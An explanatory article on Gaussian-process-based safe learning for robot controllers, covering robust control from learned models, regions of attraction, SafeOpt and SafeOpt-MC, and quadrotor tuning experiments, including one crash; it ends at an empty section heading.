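# Angela Schoellig's work on safe learning with Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

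## Why learning on a real robot is risky, and how Gaussian processes help

Angela Schoellig is a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Much of her research concerns how robots can improve with experience without failing while they learn. Working with Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich in the mid-2010s, she developed methods that let a robot use its own data to improve its controller, the rule that turns its measurements into commands, while keeping the chance of failure low. These methods are all based on Gaussian processes (GPs). A GP models an unknown function probabilistically, giving a predicted value and an uncertainty for every input.

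Schoellig took her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2013 and was an associate professor at the University of Toronto before she moved to Munich in 2022. Her stated goal is to make robots safer, more capable and more independent by having them learn from earlier trials and from one another. Her group's *Safe Robot Learning* page, on the Dynamic Systems Lab site, lists guaranteeing safety during learning among the main obstacles to using learning algorithms in the real world. She still held much the same view in October 2026, when Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that purely data-driven models often struggle to meet strict safety requirements and may need more data than is practical to collect on a real machine. They propose building control theory into the learning. Krause also still works on the subject. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement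 Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Krause, tested a newer safe-exploration method on robot hardware.

In July 2015, Berkenkamp and Schoellig presented a method that keeps a quadrotor stable while it learns, in *Safe and Robust Learning Control with Gaussian Processes*. Meanwhile, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause had introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for optimizing an unknown function without unsafe trials. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, written in 2015 for a 2016 robotics conference, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause then modified SafeOpt and applied it to a real robot for the first time.

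### A quadrotor and its controller

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors. It has to tilt to move forward, so that part of its thrust points forward. Berkenkamp and colleagues set out to improve the controller for the position of a quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, along one horizontal axis. About 70 times a second, this controller computes a desired pitch angle $u_k$ from the measured position $x_k$, the measured velocity $\dot{x}_k$ and the target position $r_k$.

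$$u_k = k_1\,(x_k - r_k) + k_2\,\dot{x}_k$$

The subscript $k$ counts time steps. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the controller parameters, the adjustable numbers in the rule. The gain $k_1$ sets how strongly the vehicle leans for each meter of position error, and $k_2$ sets how strongly it leans to oppose its own speed. This is feedback control, because each command depends on the latest measurement and changes the motion, which changes the next measurement.

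Such a loop can correct errors or amplify them. An equilibrium, here hovering at the target, is stable if a vehicle that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the vehicle also returns to it. Schoellig and colleagues define stability formally as a bound on the vehicle's later distance from the equilibrium that depends on the initial distance and shrinks to zero with it. On the quadrotor, negative gains tilt the vehicle back toward its target, while positive gains tilt it away, so the error grows until the vehicle crashes. Overly negative gains are also dangerous, typically because the vehicle overshoots, corrects too hard and swings wider each time. Berkenkamp and colleagues started with both gains at −0.4, where the vehicle flew badly but safely, and lower values made it unstable.

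With an accurate model of the quadrotor, an engineer could compute the best controller gains without flying it. The project team had no such model, because the desired pitch angle goes into the manufacturer's proprietary on-board controller and the system's time delays were unknown. Any model only approximates the real machine, so engineers usually compute a first controller from a rough model and then tune it by hand in real trials.

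Automatic tuning still requires trials. Some classical methods assume that the system is linear, which may be the assumption that made the first controller perform poorly. Others need the slope of the performance function, which is hard to estimate from noisy measurements. Genetic algorithms need neither linearity nor slopes, but they typically require an impractical number of trials. Each trial on a real vehicle takes time and causes wear, and a bad trial can destroy the vehicle.

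Robust control, which dates from the 1980s, offers a different kind of protection. The engineer states how wrong the model could be, then designs one controller that keeps the system stable for every model within that range. A toy system shows the benefit and the drawback of this approach. Its error $e$ evolves as $e_{k+1} = e_k + b\,u_k$, where $u_k$ is the command and $b$ is the strength of its effect. The controller sets $u_k = -c\,e_k$, where $c$ is the gain. Each step then multiplies the error by $1 - bc$, so the error dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

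If the model has $b = 1$, the best gain is $c = 1$, which removes the error in a single step. But if the true value of $b$ is 2.5, the same gain multiplies the error by −1.5 at each step, and the system diverges. An engineer who is sure only that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5 can choose $c = 2/3$, which shrinks the error by at least a third at every step for any $b$ in that range. If $b$ really is 1, this gain corrects the error more slowly than $c = 1$ would, because a third of the error remains after each step.

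Measurements could reduce that loss of performance. If data narrowed $b$ to between 0.8 and 1.2, a gain of 1 would be stable across the whole range and would remove at least 80% of the error per step. Berkenkamp and Schoellig point out that traditional robust control keeps the stated range fixed during operation. Learning methods updated their models and often performed very well afterward, but they did not guarantee stability during learning because they did not account for the mismatch between the learned model and the real system. Combining the two approaches requires a learned model with a usable estimate of its own error.

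### Gaussian process regression

Regression means estimating an unknown function $f$ of an input $a$ from noisy samples. The mathematics is the same in the robust-control and tuning papers, but the functions differ. In the robust-control paper, $a$ is the vehicle's state together with the command, and $f$ is the error in the model's prediction of the next state. In the tuning paper, $a$ is the pair of gains, and $f$ is the performance score of a whole flight.

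A GP begins with a prior, a description of which functions are plausible before any data arrive. It treats the values of $f$ at different inputs as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two choices fix this distribution. One is the prior mean, which both papers set to zero. The other is the kernel $k(a, a')$, which gives the covariance between the function values at inputs $a$ and $a'$, or in other words how strongly the two values are related. A common choice, and the one in the robust-control paper, is the squared-exponential kernel:

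$$k(a, a') = \sigma_\eta^2 \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(a - a')^{\mathrm T} M^{-2} (a - a')\right)$$

Here $\sigma_\eta$ is the prior standard deviation, which sets how far function values typically lie from the mean. $M$ is a diagonal matrix with one length-scale for each input dimension, which sets how far the input must move in that dimension before the function value can change a lot. Two function values have a correlation of 0.61 when their inputs are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales, and 0.01 at three, so a measurement carries almost no information that far away.

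Finally, each measurement $\hat{f}_i$ equals the true value $f(a_i)$ plus noise, a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\omega^2$. In the quadrotor flights, the sensors were precise, and the noise term mostly represented small differences in the vehicle's starting position.

After $n$ measurements, the posterior (the prior updated with the data) is again Gaussian at any new input $a^*$. Its mean and variance are:

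$$\mu_n(a^*) = \mathbf{k}_n(a^*)\left(K_n + \sigma_\omega^2 I\right)^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{f}}_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a^*) = k(a^*, a^*) - \mathbf{k}_n(a^*)\left(K_n + \sigma_\omega^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n^{\mathrm T}(a^*)$$

The column $\hat{\mathbf{f}}_n$ contains the $n$ measurements. The row $\mathbf{k}_n(a^*)$ contains the kernel values between the new input and each past input, $K_n$ is the $n \times n$ table of kernel values among the past inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on how closely the new input is related to each past one. The variance starts at its prior value, $k(a^*, a^*)$, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that the data remove. The measured values do not appear in the variance formula, so once the kernel and noise settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements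 were taken, and a surprising result does not increase it.

For example, suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and a first, mediocre controller scores −0.5.

| Distance from the tested input, in length-scales | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian process's prediction is close to the measurement near the tested point, but three length-scales away it is nearly the same as the prior, which is the prediction before any flight.

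Everything in this table depends on the length-scale, which is an assumption. A longer one would extend the region of low uncertainty over untested inputs. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a car on unknown terrain whose height follows a cosine wave, with a gap in the measurements. A GP whose settings they fitted to the data had suitably wide uncertainty bands across the gap. With badly chosen settings, the predicted terrain can be wrong and the bands too narrow, so the model is overconfident where it has no data. Berkenkamp and Schoellig fitted the settings to data in the robust-control paper. For the tuning flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead chose them by hand before the experiment, and they recommend cautious values, meaning short length-scales and large variances. These values require extra flights because each measurement then provides less information about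 untested inputs.

### Ordinary Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to an unknown function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate, using a model such as a GP to choose each trial. It suits controller tuning because a test flight takes more time and effort than the computation that chooses it. Other groups had already used it to tune the gaits of legged robots and the motion of a snake-like robot, and they found good parameters within a few experiments.

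A popular version, which Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger analyzed in 2010, uses the upper confidence bound. The next trial is the input with the largest sum of predicted mean and scaled uncertainty:

$$a_n = \arg\max_{a}\; \mu_{n-1}(a) + \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(a)$$

The confidence multiplier $\beta_n$ is the number of standard deviations added to the predicted mean. The sum can be high because the mean is high or because the standard deviation is high, in which case the true value could be well above the prediction. Each trial reduces the uncertainty around the tested input, so the search gradually rules out poor regions. Under suitable assumptions about the function's regularity, the search provably finds the global maximum, whereas simpler methods can get stuck at a local one.

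On a robot, this rule causes trouble in the first few trials. With $\beta = 2$, the sum in the example above is −0.30 at the tested input, 1.29 one length-scale away, 1.91 at two and 1.99 at three. The rule therefore favors inputs far from the only controller that anyone has flown, where the GP has no information. A better first score weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the first controller had scored +0.8, the largest sum would be about 1.4 length-scales away, where the standard deviation is still 0.93.

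Berkenkamp and colleagues let both of their quadrotor's gains range from −0.6 to 0.1 and used a length-scale of 0.05. They worked out that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with both gains at 0.1, the corner of the search range farthest from the starting controller and ten length-scales away in each gain. With both gains positive, the vehicle would have been unstable on its first trial.

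The rule works as intended as an optimization method, but its formula has no term for the harm that a trial can do, so a crash counts as one more informative low score. Methods that climb the slope of the performance function take small steps and typically improve the controller each time, which tends to keep it stable, but they don't search globally. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams added constraints to Bayesian optimization in 2014, but their method could still try parameters that broke a constraint, because they did not treat the constraints as critical to safety.

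The Schoellig, Berkenkamp and Krause papers use the GP's uncertainty both to choose trials and to rule them out. They define "safe" in two ways. In the 2015 robust-control paper, a controller is safe if it keeps the vehicle stable around its operating point for every model that is plausible given the data. In the SafeOpt papers, a set of controller parameters is safe if its performance, or another measured quantity such as the vehicle's motion, stays on the right side of a fixed threshold when the robot tries it.

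## Safety as stability for every model the data allow

In their 2015 paper, Berkenkamp and Schoellig use the vehicle's data to compute a linear model with an interval around each parameter. They then compute one robust controller that keeps the vehicle stable for every combination of values inside those intervals. They repeat both computations as more data arrive.

### From flight data to a set of models

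The state $x_k$ is the list of numbers, such as position, velocity and tilt, that describes the vehicle's motion at time step $k$. Berkenkamp and Schoellig write the next state as the sum of two functions of the current state and command:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + g(x_k, u_k)$$

Here $f$ is what the engineer knows, for instance from physics, and $g$ is everything that $f$ leaves out. The prediction error $x_{k+1} - f(x_k, u_k)$ at each time step is a noisy sample of $g$. They fit a separate GP to each component of this error. A single GP for all components could also use the correlations between them, but its matrix would usually be too big to invert efficiently.

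The next step updates the operating point, the state and constant command at which the vehicle stays put. If $f$ is slightly wrong, the operating point derived from it is too. The algorithm therefore looks for a state $x_s$, as close as possible to the old operating point, and a command $u_s$ that satisfy $x_s = f(x_s, u_s) + \mu(x_s, u_s)$, where $\mu$ is the GPs' mean prediction.

Near this point, small deviations $\tilde{x}_k = x_k - x_s$ and $\tilde{u}_k = u_k - u_s$ evolve almost linearly, as $\tilde{x}_{k+1} = A\tilde{x}_k + B\tilde{u}_k$. The entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$ are slopes. Each tells how much one component of the next state changes per unit change in one component of the current state or command. GPs are convenient here because the derivative of a GP is also a GP, so the data that predict $g$ also give a mean and a standard deviation for each of its slopes. Berkenkamp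 and Schoellig add the known slopes of $f$ and take two standard deviations on either side, which is roughly a 95% interval for each entry. The result is a whole family of linear models:

$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} = (A + A_u \circ \Delta_x)\,\tilde{x}_k + (B + B_u \circ \Delta_u)\,\tilde{u}_k$$

The matrices $A_u$ and $B_u$ contain the half-widths of the intervals, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_u$ can independently take any value between −1 and 1.

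The toy system $e_{k+1} = e_k + b\,u_k$ has one uncertain slope, $b$. If the prior standard deviation and length-scale are both 1, the interval for $b$ before any data runs from −2 to 2. No gain is stable for every value in that interval, because a command that reduces the error when $b$ is positive increases it when $b$ is negative. Suppose someone tries the commands 0.5 and −0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the error moves by exactly 0.5 each way. The interval for $b$ shrinks to between 0.72 and 1.47. A gain of 1 is then stable for every value in the interval and removes at least half of the error at each step.

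### One controller for the whole family

The controller has the form $u_k = K(x_k - x_s) + u_s$, where $K$ is the gain matrix. Because the family contains infinitely many models, Berkenkamp and Schoellig cannot check each one. They look instead for a single Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step under every model in the family, every model returns to the operating point.

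For a quadratic function $V(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}^{\mathrm T} Q^{-1} \tilde{x}$, this requirement can be written as linear matrix inequalities, which require certain matrices, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to be positive definite. The product of the gains $K$ and the matrix $Q$ would make the conditions nonlinear, so the solver uses $Q$ and $R = KQ$ as the unknowns and then recovers $K = RQ^{-1}$. This makes the problem convex, and standard software can solve it efficiently. The solver also minimizes an upper bound on how strongly disturbances can affect a weighted combination of tracking errors and commands.

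Using one Lyapunov function for all the models makes the computation fast but may make the method more cautious than necessary, as Berkenkamp and Schoellig noted in *Learning-based Robust Control*, a 2014 workshop paper that tested an earlier version in simulation. The method cannot find controllers that would stabilize every model but require a different Lyapunov function for each.

If the intervals are too wide, the problem has no solution. The algorithm then multiplies every interval by the largest factor $\alpha < 1$ for which a solution exists. The resulting controller is provably stable only for models within the smaller intervals. This is most likely to happen early, when data are scarce and the true system could easily lie outside those intervals.

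### The quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and Schoellig tested the method on the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and measured its full state with an overhead camera system. To show that the method applies broadly, they used no prior model and set $f(x_k, u_k) = x_k$, which predicts that the state never changes. The GPs therefore had to learn all the dynamics, including the effect of the manufacturer's on-board controller. To account for delays, they also gave the GPs the two previous commands as inputs.

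A person flew the quadrotor manually while a computer recorded states and commands 80 times a second. Berkenkamp and Schoellig fitted the kernel settings to the first 800 samples, or ten seconds of flight. They then computed four controllers, from 800, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 samples, the largest set covering 37.5 seconds of flight. Each took about one second to compute on a 2 GHz dual-core processor. In the test, the target position jumped by one meter in $x$ and $y$ at the same time, while separately learned robust controllers held the height and heading.

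The vehicle remained stable, and its tracking error fell as the number of samples grew. The controller from 800 samples tracked better in $y$ than in $x$. Berkenkamp and Schoellig explain that the early data contained more motion in $y$, so the GPs had less uncertainty in that direction. With 3,000 samples, the controller tracked about equally well in both directions, as expected for a symmetric vehicle.

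These flights show that the controllers improve with data, but they provide less evidence about safe exploration because the data came from manual flight and the robot never had to choose its own risky trials. Berkenkamp and Schoellig also reported no flights with a controller based on the mean prediction alone, so it is unclear whether the robust design prevented any crashes.

### How much the guarantee covers

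The guarantee is local because the linear model is accurate only near the operating point, and the method does not compute how far from that point the controller still works. The method also requires measurements of the full state, whereas SafeOpt does not because it needs no model of the dynamics.

The kernel settings must also reflect the true uncertainty. Berkenkamp and Schoellig suggest deriving them from known limits on the model error, or fitting them to data from an expert pilot or from automatic operation "where the controller is allowed to fail". With that last option, the guarantee does not cover the period when the data are collected.

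The stability proof requires all the matrix entries to be inside their intervals at once, but each interval has only a 95% chance of containing its own entry. For ten independent entries, the chance that all are inside is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and a system with three state variables and one command already has twelve entries. Berkenkamp and Schoellig acknowledge that values outside the two-standard-deviation intervals may cause problems, but only "in very rare cases". To raise the joint chance to 95% for ten independent entries, the intervals would have to extend 2.8 standard deviations each way, which would make them 40% wider and the controller more cautious.

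Still, 60% is only the chance that the proof applies. The chance that the vehicle stays stable can be much higher, because a controller that tolerates the worst combination of all the intervals will often tolerate one entry slightly outside its interval. Results from von Rohr, Neumann-Brosig and Trimpe (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes*, support this. The three researchers applied the 2015 method to GP models of two simulated nonlinear systems and repeated each experiment 25 times. Whenever the method found a controller, it was stable.

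They themselves object that the 2015 method is too cautious, because it treats the least likely models in the family as seriously as the most likely ones. They replace the separate intervals with one joint region that has a chosen probability, 98% in their tests, of containing all the entries at once. They draw sample models from this region, look for the controller with the lowest average cost, and accept it only if it stabilizes at least 98% of a new set of samples.

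On a benchmark with 18 uncertain entries, this design had a lower expected cost than the 2015 method at every level of uncertainty, and it found controllers at levels where the older method found none. The tradeoff was that its controllers failed to stabilize up to 0.3% of 10,000 sampled systems. On one of the two nonlinear systems, a controller that ignored uncertainty performed better than both robust designs, which von Rohr and colleagues take as a sign that the GP may have overestimated its uncertainty.

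Their formula for the number of fresh samples appears to be missing a square. At their settings, it gives about 350 samples, while the inequality they cite requires about 34,500. Checking a sample takes little computation, so this would be easy to fix.

### Beyond the operating point

An upright pendulum with a weak motor can recover from a small tilt but not from a large one. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its equilibrium. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Berkenkamp, Moriconi, Schoellig and Krause developed a way to learn this region for a fixed controller without leaving it.

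They start with a Lyapunov function $V$ and a small region that they know to be safe. The rate at which $V$ changes is

$$\dot{V}(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\bigr)$$

where $f$ and $g$ now describe the system with its controller running. Because $\dot{V}$ depends linearly on $g$, a GP for $g$ also gives a GP for $\dot{V}$. The algorithm checks a grid of states and requires the upper end of the confidence interval for $\dot{V}$ to be below $-L\tau$ at each one. Here $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\dot{V}$, an upper limit on how fast it can change from one state to the next. This margin covers the states between grid points. The estimated region is the largest set of the form $V(x) \le c$ in which every grid point passes. The algorithm then takes its next measurement at the most uncertain state inside that region, so here, unlike in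 the quadrotor flights, it chooses its own experiments.

In simulation, the team gave the algorithm a pendulum model that omitted friction and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. A region of attraction computed from this model alone included states from which the real pendulum would have fallen. After 100 measurements, the learned region was larger than the initial one and lay entirely inside the true region.

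The proof requires a known limit on the RKHS norm of $g$, a measure of how complex $g$ is relative to the kernel. It also assumes a way to steer the system to each chosen state without leaving the safe region. Moreover, the experiment used far narrower confidence intervals than the proof does. The proof sets the confidence multiplier to $\sqrt{\beta_n}$, with

$$\beta_n = 2B_g + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)$$

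where $B_g$ is the limit on the norm, $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can provide about $g$, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 measurements, $\delta = 0.05$ and a $\gamma_n$ of only 1, the multiplier would exceed 360. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, criticize earlier work that combined GPs with robust control for replacing proven intervals with heuristic ones. With this substitution, they write, "all guarantees are lost in the end". They use a newer and tighter bound that a computer can evaluate directly, although it too needs a limit on the norm.

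*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that improves a controller beyond its original design while enlarging its region of attraction. Reinforcement learning means learning a controller from experience to reduce a long-term penalty. The algorithm adjusts the controller, computes the region in which it is provably stable, takes the most informative measurement inside that region, and updates the GP. If an adjustment shrinks the region, the algorithm can return to the previous controller.

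They tested it on another simulated pendulum, with a small neural network as the controller. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown, the controller performed much better than at the start, and the pendulum had never fallen. They again set the multiplier to 2, and they note that the stability condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than jointly at all states. The matrix entries had the same limitation, but neighboring states are strongly correlated, so the joint probability falls more slowly as the number of states grows than it would if the states were independent.

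The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points, while a quadrotor with twelve needs $10^{24}$. In the published reviews from NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, reviewers considered the problem important but criticized the experiments for covering only one simple system. The choice of Lyapunov function also limits the method, because a poorly shaped one certifies only part of the true region. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), which Berkenkamp and Krause coauthored, addresses this by training a neural network as the Lyapunov function.

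More recent work keeps the same basic approach. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) combines one GP per state dimension with a high-probability limit on the model error. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original goal of learning during operation. Its controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain the true one. The error bound holds with one joint probability for all states and every GP update, rather than a separate probability for each.

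Dubied and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated quadrotor flying close to the ground, where the airflow is hard to model. The controller still needs a known bound on the RKHS norm. They concede that a rigorous and reasonably tight bound is hard to obtain, and suggest estimating the norm from data and adding a margin. Also, for some systems, the matrix inequalities used to construct the tube have no solution.

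## Safety as a threshold that no trial may cross

SafeOpt has no model of the dynamics, so it defines safety by the score $J(a)$ of a whole flight with controller parameters $a$. The engineer chooses a safety threshold $J_{\min}$ and supplies an initial safe set, which can be a single controller that flies badly but scores above the threshold. Every controller the robot tries after that should also score at least $J_{\min}$, with high probability.

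A score above the threshold does not guarantee stability, but Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable vehicle typically scores much worse than a stable one if the flight lasts long enough. The threshold is therefore a reasonable test of a controller that has already flown. Predicting the score of a controller that has not flown is harder, and a later experiment went wrong at this step.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

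Before trial $n$, the GP gives every candidate $a$ a confidence interval with these upper and lower ends:

$$u_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) + \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(a), \qquad l_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) - \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(a)$$

The safe set $S_n$ contains every candidate whose lower end is at or above the threshold:

$$S_n = \{\,a : l_n(a) \ge J_{\min}\,\}$$

Within the safe set, the algorithm looks for candidates that are worth a flight. The potential maximizers $M_n$ are those that could still turn out to be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end anywhere:

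$$M_n = \{\,a \in S_n : u_n(a) \ge \max_{a'} l_n(a')\,\}$$

The potential expanders $G_n$ are safe candidates whose trial could enlarge the safe set. To test a safe candidate $a$, the algorithm recomputes the GP as if a flight at $a$ had returned the most favorable plausible score, $u_n(a)$. If at least one candidate outside the safe set would then qualify as safe, $a$ is a potential expander.

The next trial is the most uncertain candidate in either group:

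$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, G_n \cup M_n} \bigl(u_n(a) - l_n(a)\bigr)$$

The robot flies with these parameters, the algorithm updates the GP with the score, and the cycle repeats until the user stops it or the widest remaining interval is narrow enough. The algorithm then recommends the safe candidate whose interval has the highest lower bound.

SafeOpt sometimes flies mediocre controllers at the edge of the safe set because testing them can expand the set to include better ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe candidate whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule ended up further from the best reachable value on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored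 low-scoring points at the boundary that it needed to test to reach better parameters.

SafeOpt cannot find every good controller. If a band of unsafe parameters separates the best controllers from the starting point, a method that never enters the band may be unable to learn what lies beyond it. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the safely reachable optimum, the best value that an algorithm could reach by expanding the initial safe set step by step.

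Their original algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the score to extend the safe set. A new candidate $a'$ counts as safe if some candidate $a$ already in the safe set satisfies $l_n(a) - L\,\lVert a - a'\rVert \ge J_{\min}$. The score at $a$ is then high enough that even the steepest possible drop on the way to $a'$ would not take it below the threshold.

For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped $L$ and used the GP's lower bound, as in the definition of $S_n$ above. They did this because $L$ is one more number to choose, and a wrong value either makes the search too conservative or lets unsafe parameters through. The kernel already contains an assumption about how fast the score can change, and engineers may find a length-scale easier to judge than a maximum slope. Sui and colleagues had already remarked that the confidence intervals alone could certify safety in practice.

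The change requires more computation, because each check for an expander now means recomputing the GP. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid most of this work by first finding the most uncertain potential maximizer. They then check only the candidates that are more uncertain than it, starting with the most uncertain, and stop at the first expander.

### The safe set in numbers

In a simple example, a controller has one parameter, $a$, and the safety threshold is 0. The starting controller, at $a = 0$, scores 2. The GP uses a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale and prior standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

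With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound reaches zero at a distance of 0.82 from the start, where the GP predicts a score of 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The safe set therefore runs from −0.82 to 0.82. Every point in it is still both a potential maximizer and a potential expander, so SafeOpt next tries one of the two edges, where the uncertainty is highest.

Suppose it flies at 0.82 and the score is 1.4, about what the GP predicted. The safe set then grows to between −0.90 and 1.34. If the score is only 0.2, the right edge hardly moves, to 0.83, but the left edge moves out to −1.13, further than after the good result. Because the measured score falls toward the right, the GP predicts that it rises toward the left, although there have been no trials there.

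The size of the first step depends heavily on the settings. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 shrinks the initial interval from ±0.82 to ±0.60, and halving the length-scale while keeping $\beta$ at 2 shrinks it to ±0.41. The engineer cannot tell from one flight which length-scale is right. If the engineer assumes a length-scale of 1 and the true one is 0.5, the algorithm's first step is twice as large as it should be.

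### Thirty flights with a linear controller

The 2016 experiment used the two-gain position controller described earlier, with separate controllers for the other directions and the heading. In each trial, the target jumped by one meter, and the computer scored the next five seconds. The score penalized position error, speed, pitch angle, angular velocity and the size of the commands, so a controller lost points for violent maneuvers as well as for missing the target.

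Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the search range into 10,000 candidates and deliberately included the positive gains, which an engineer would normally exclude. They set $\beta = 2$ and started with both gains at −0.4. They chose a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher performance curves than the squared-exponential kernel. They set the length-scale to 0.05, reflecting their belief that moving a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 can greatly change the performance.

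The threshold has to be somewhat below the starting controller's score, because otherwise the algorithm could not classify any neighboring controller as safe. The text makes clear that the threshold of zero is meant to be just below that score, but the performance formula as printed gives the starting controller a negative score.

The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains while the GP learned the shape of the safe region there. SafeOpt next took larger steps to expand the region, then sampled more densely around the best gains. After 30 trials, the vehicle responded quickly and smoothly, whereas the first controller had performed poorly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. The computations took well under a second per trial on a laptop, so the flights could continue without anyone stepping in.

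This is good evidence that the method can work on a real machine, especially since the search range contained unstable gains on both sides of the good ones. It is much weaker evidence about how often the method fails. Even if the 30 trials had been independent, zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per trial. They were not independent, because each choice depended on earlier results and all the trials belonged to one tuning run.

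There was also no control group. The team described the unstable point where ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started, but did not test it in flight. That comparison is convincing for the first trial. It does not show how SafeOpt would compare with a cautious engineer, or with a search that took small steps from the starting gains.

### The crash

A harder case appeared in the follow-up paper, which first circulated as a preprint in 2016. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, tuned a nonlinear controller on the same quadrotor. This controller computes a desired acceleration from the errors in position and velocity, then works out the tilt that would produce it:

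$$\ddot{x}_c = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,(x_{\mathrm{des}} - x) + \frac{2\zeta}{\tau}\,(\dot{x}_{\mathrm{des}} - \dot{x})$$

The parameters are the time constant $\tau$, which sets how quickly the vehicle should close the gap, and the damping ratio $\zeta$, which sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The search began at $\tau = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 0.8$. A smaller $\tau$ makes the controller more aggressive. At $\tau = 0.3$, it reacts to a given position error nine times as strongly as at $\tau = 0.9$.

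The task was again a one-meter step, but the score was now only the root-mean-square tracking error, an average that gives large errors more weight. When the team also used this score as the only measure of safety, SafeOpt classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Time constants this low produce high gains, which amplify measurement noise. The vehicle crashed badly, and the team stopped the experiment.

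The shape of the score explains this. In the earlier flights, an aggressive controller lost points for large commands and fast rotation even while it still flew, so the score could decline before the vehicle became unstable. Tracking error includes no such penalty, so a more aggressive controller, which reaches the target sooner, scores better until its gains are so high that the vehicle crashes and the score drops abruptly. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this drop violates the assumptions that justify using a GP for exploration. They had set the length-scales to 0.05 to encourage caution, and later judged their settings conservative for the real system. A short length-scale limits how far the algorithm extrapolates, but the GP still models scores as changing gradually between neighboring parameters.

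### Separate limits for separate dangers

Their remedy is SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". It separates what the robot should do well from what it must not do. Besides the performance $f(a)$, the engineer defines safety measures $g_1(a), \dots, g_q(a)$, each shifted so that zero is its limit. The GP models all of these functions, and can include correlations between them. A candidate now belongs to the safe set only if the lower bound of every safety measure is at least zero:

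$$S_n = S_0 \cup \{\,a : l_n^i(a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, q\,\}$$

Here $S_0$ is the initial safe set, which stays in $S_n$ regardless of later measurements. The potential maximizers depend only on the performance, while the potential expanders depend on the safety measures. The algorithm picks the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions. Each flight measures all the functions, so an extra constraint does not require an extra flight. The functions may have different units, however, and a width in meters is not directly comparable to one in radians per second. The team suggests dividing each width by the expected scale of its function before comparing the widths.

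For the nonlinear controller, they added a limit on how fast the vehicle may rotate. A quadrotor that oscillates around its target has a high angular velocity, so they set

$$g_2(a) = 0.5 - \max_k |\omega_{x,k}|$$

where $\omega_{x,k}$ is the angular velocity at time step $k$ in radians per second. The margin was thin, because the vehicle could hardly perform the one-meter step at less than 0.4 radians per second.

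With this limit in place, the search stopped expanding toward smaller time constants before it violated a constraint. Instead, it tried higher damping ratios, which kept the rotation moderate and made slightly smaller time constants acceptable. The best parameters were in that corner of the safe set.

The comparison between the two searches is the most informative experiment in this line of work because the vehicle, controller and task were the same and only the definition of safety differed. It also shows that the method depends on the engineer knowing in advance which quantity gives warning of a crash. Angular velocity is a sensible choice for a quadrotor, but on a less familiar machine the engineer may not recognize the right quantity until something has broken.

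### Circles, and learning to fly faster

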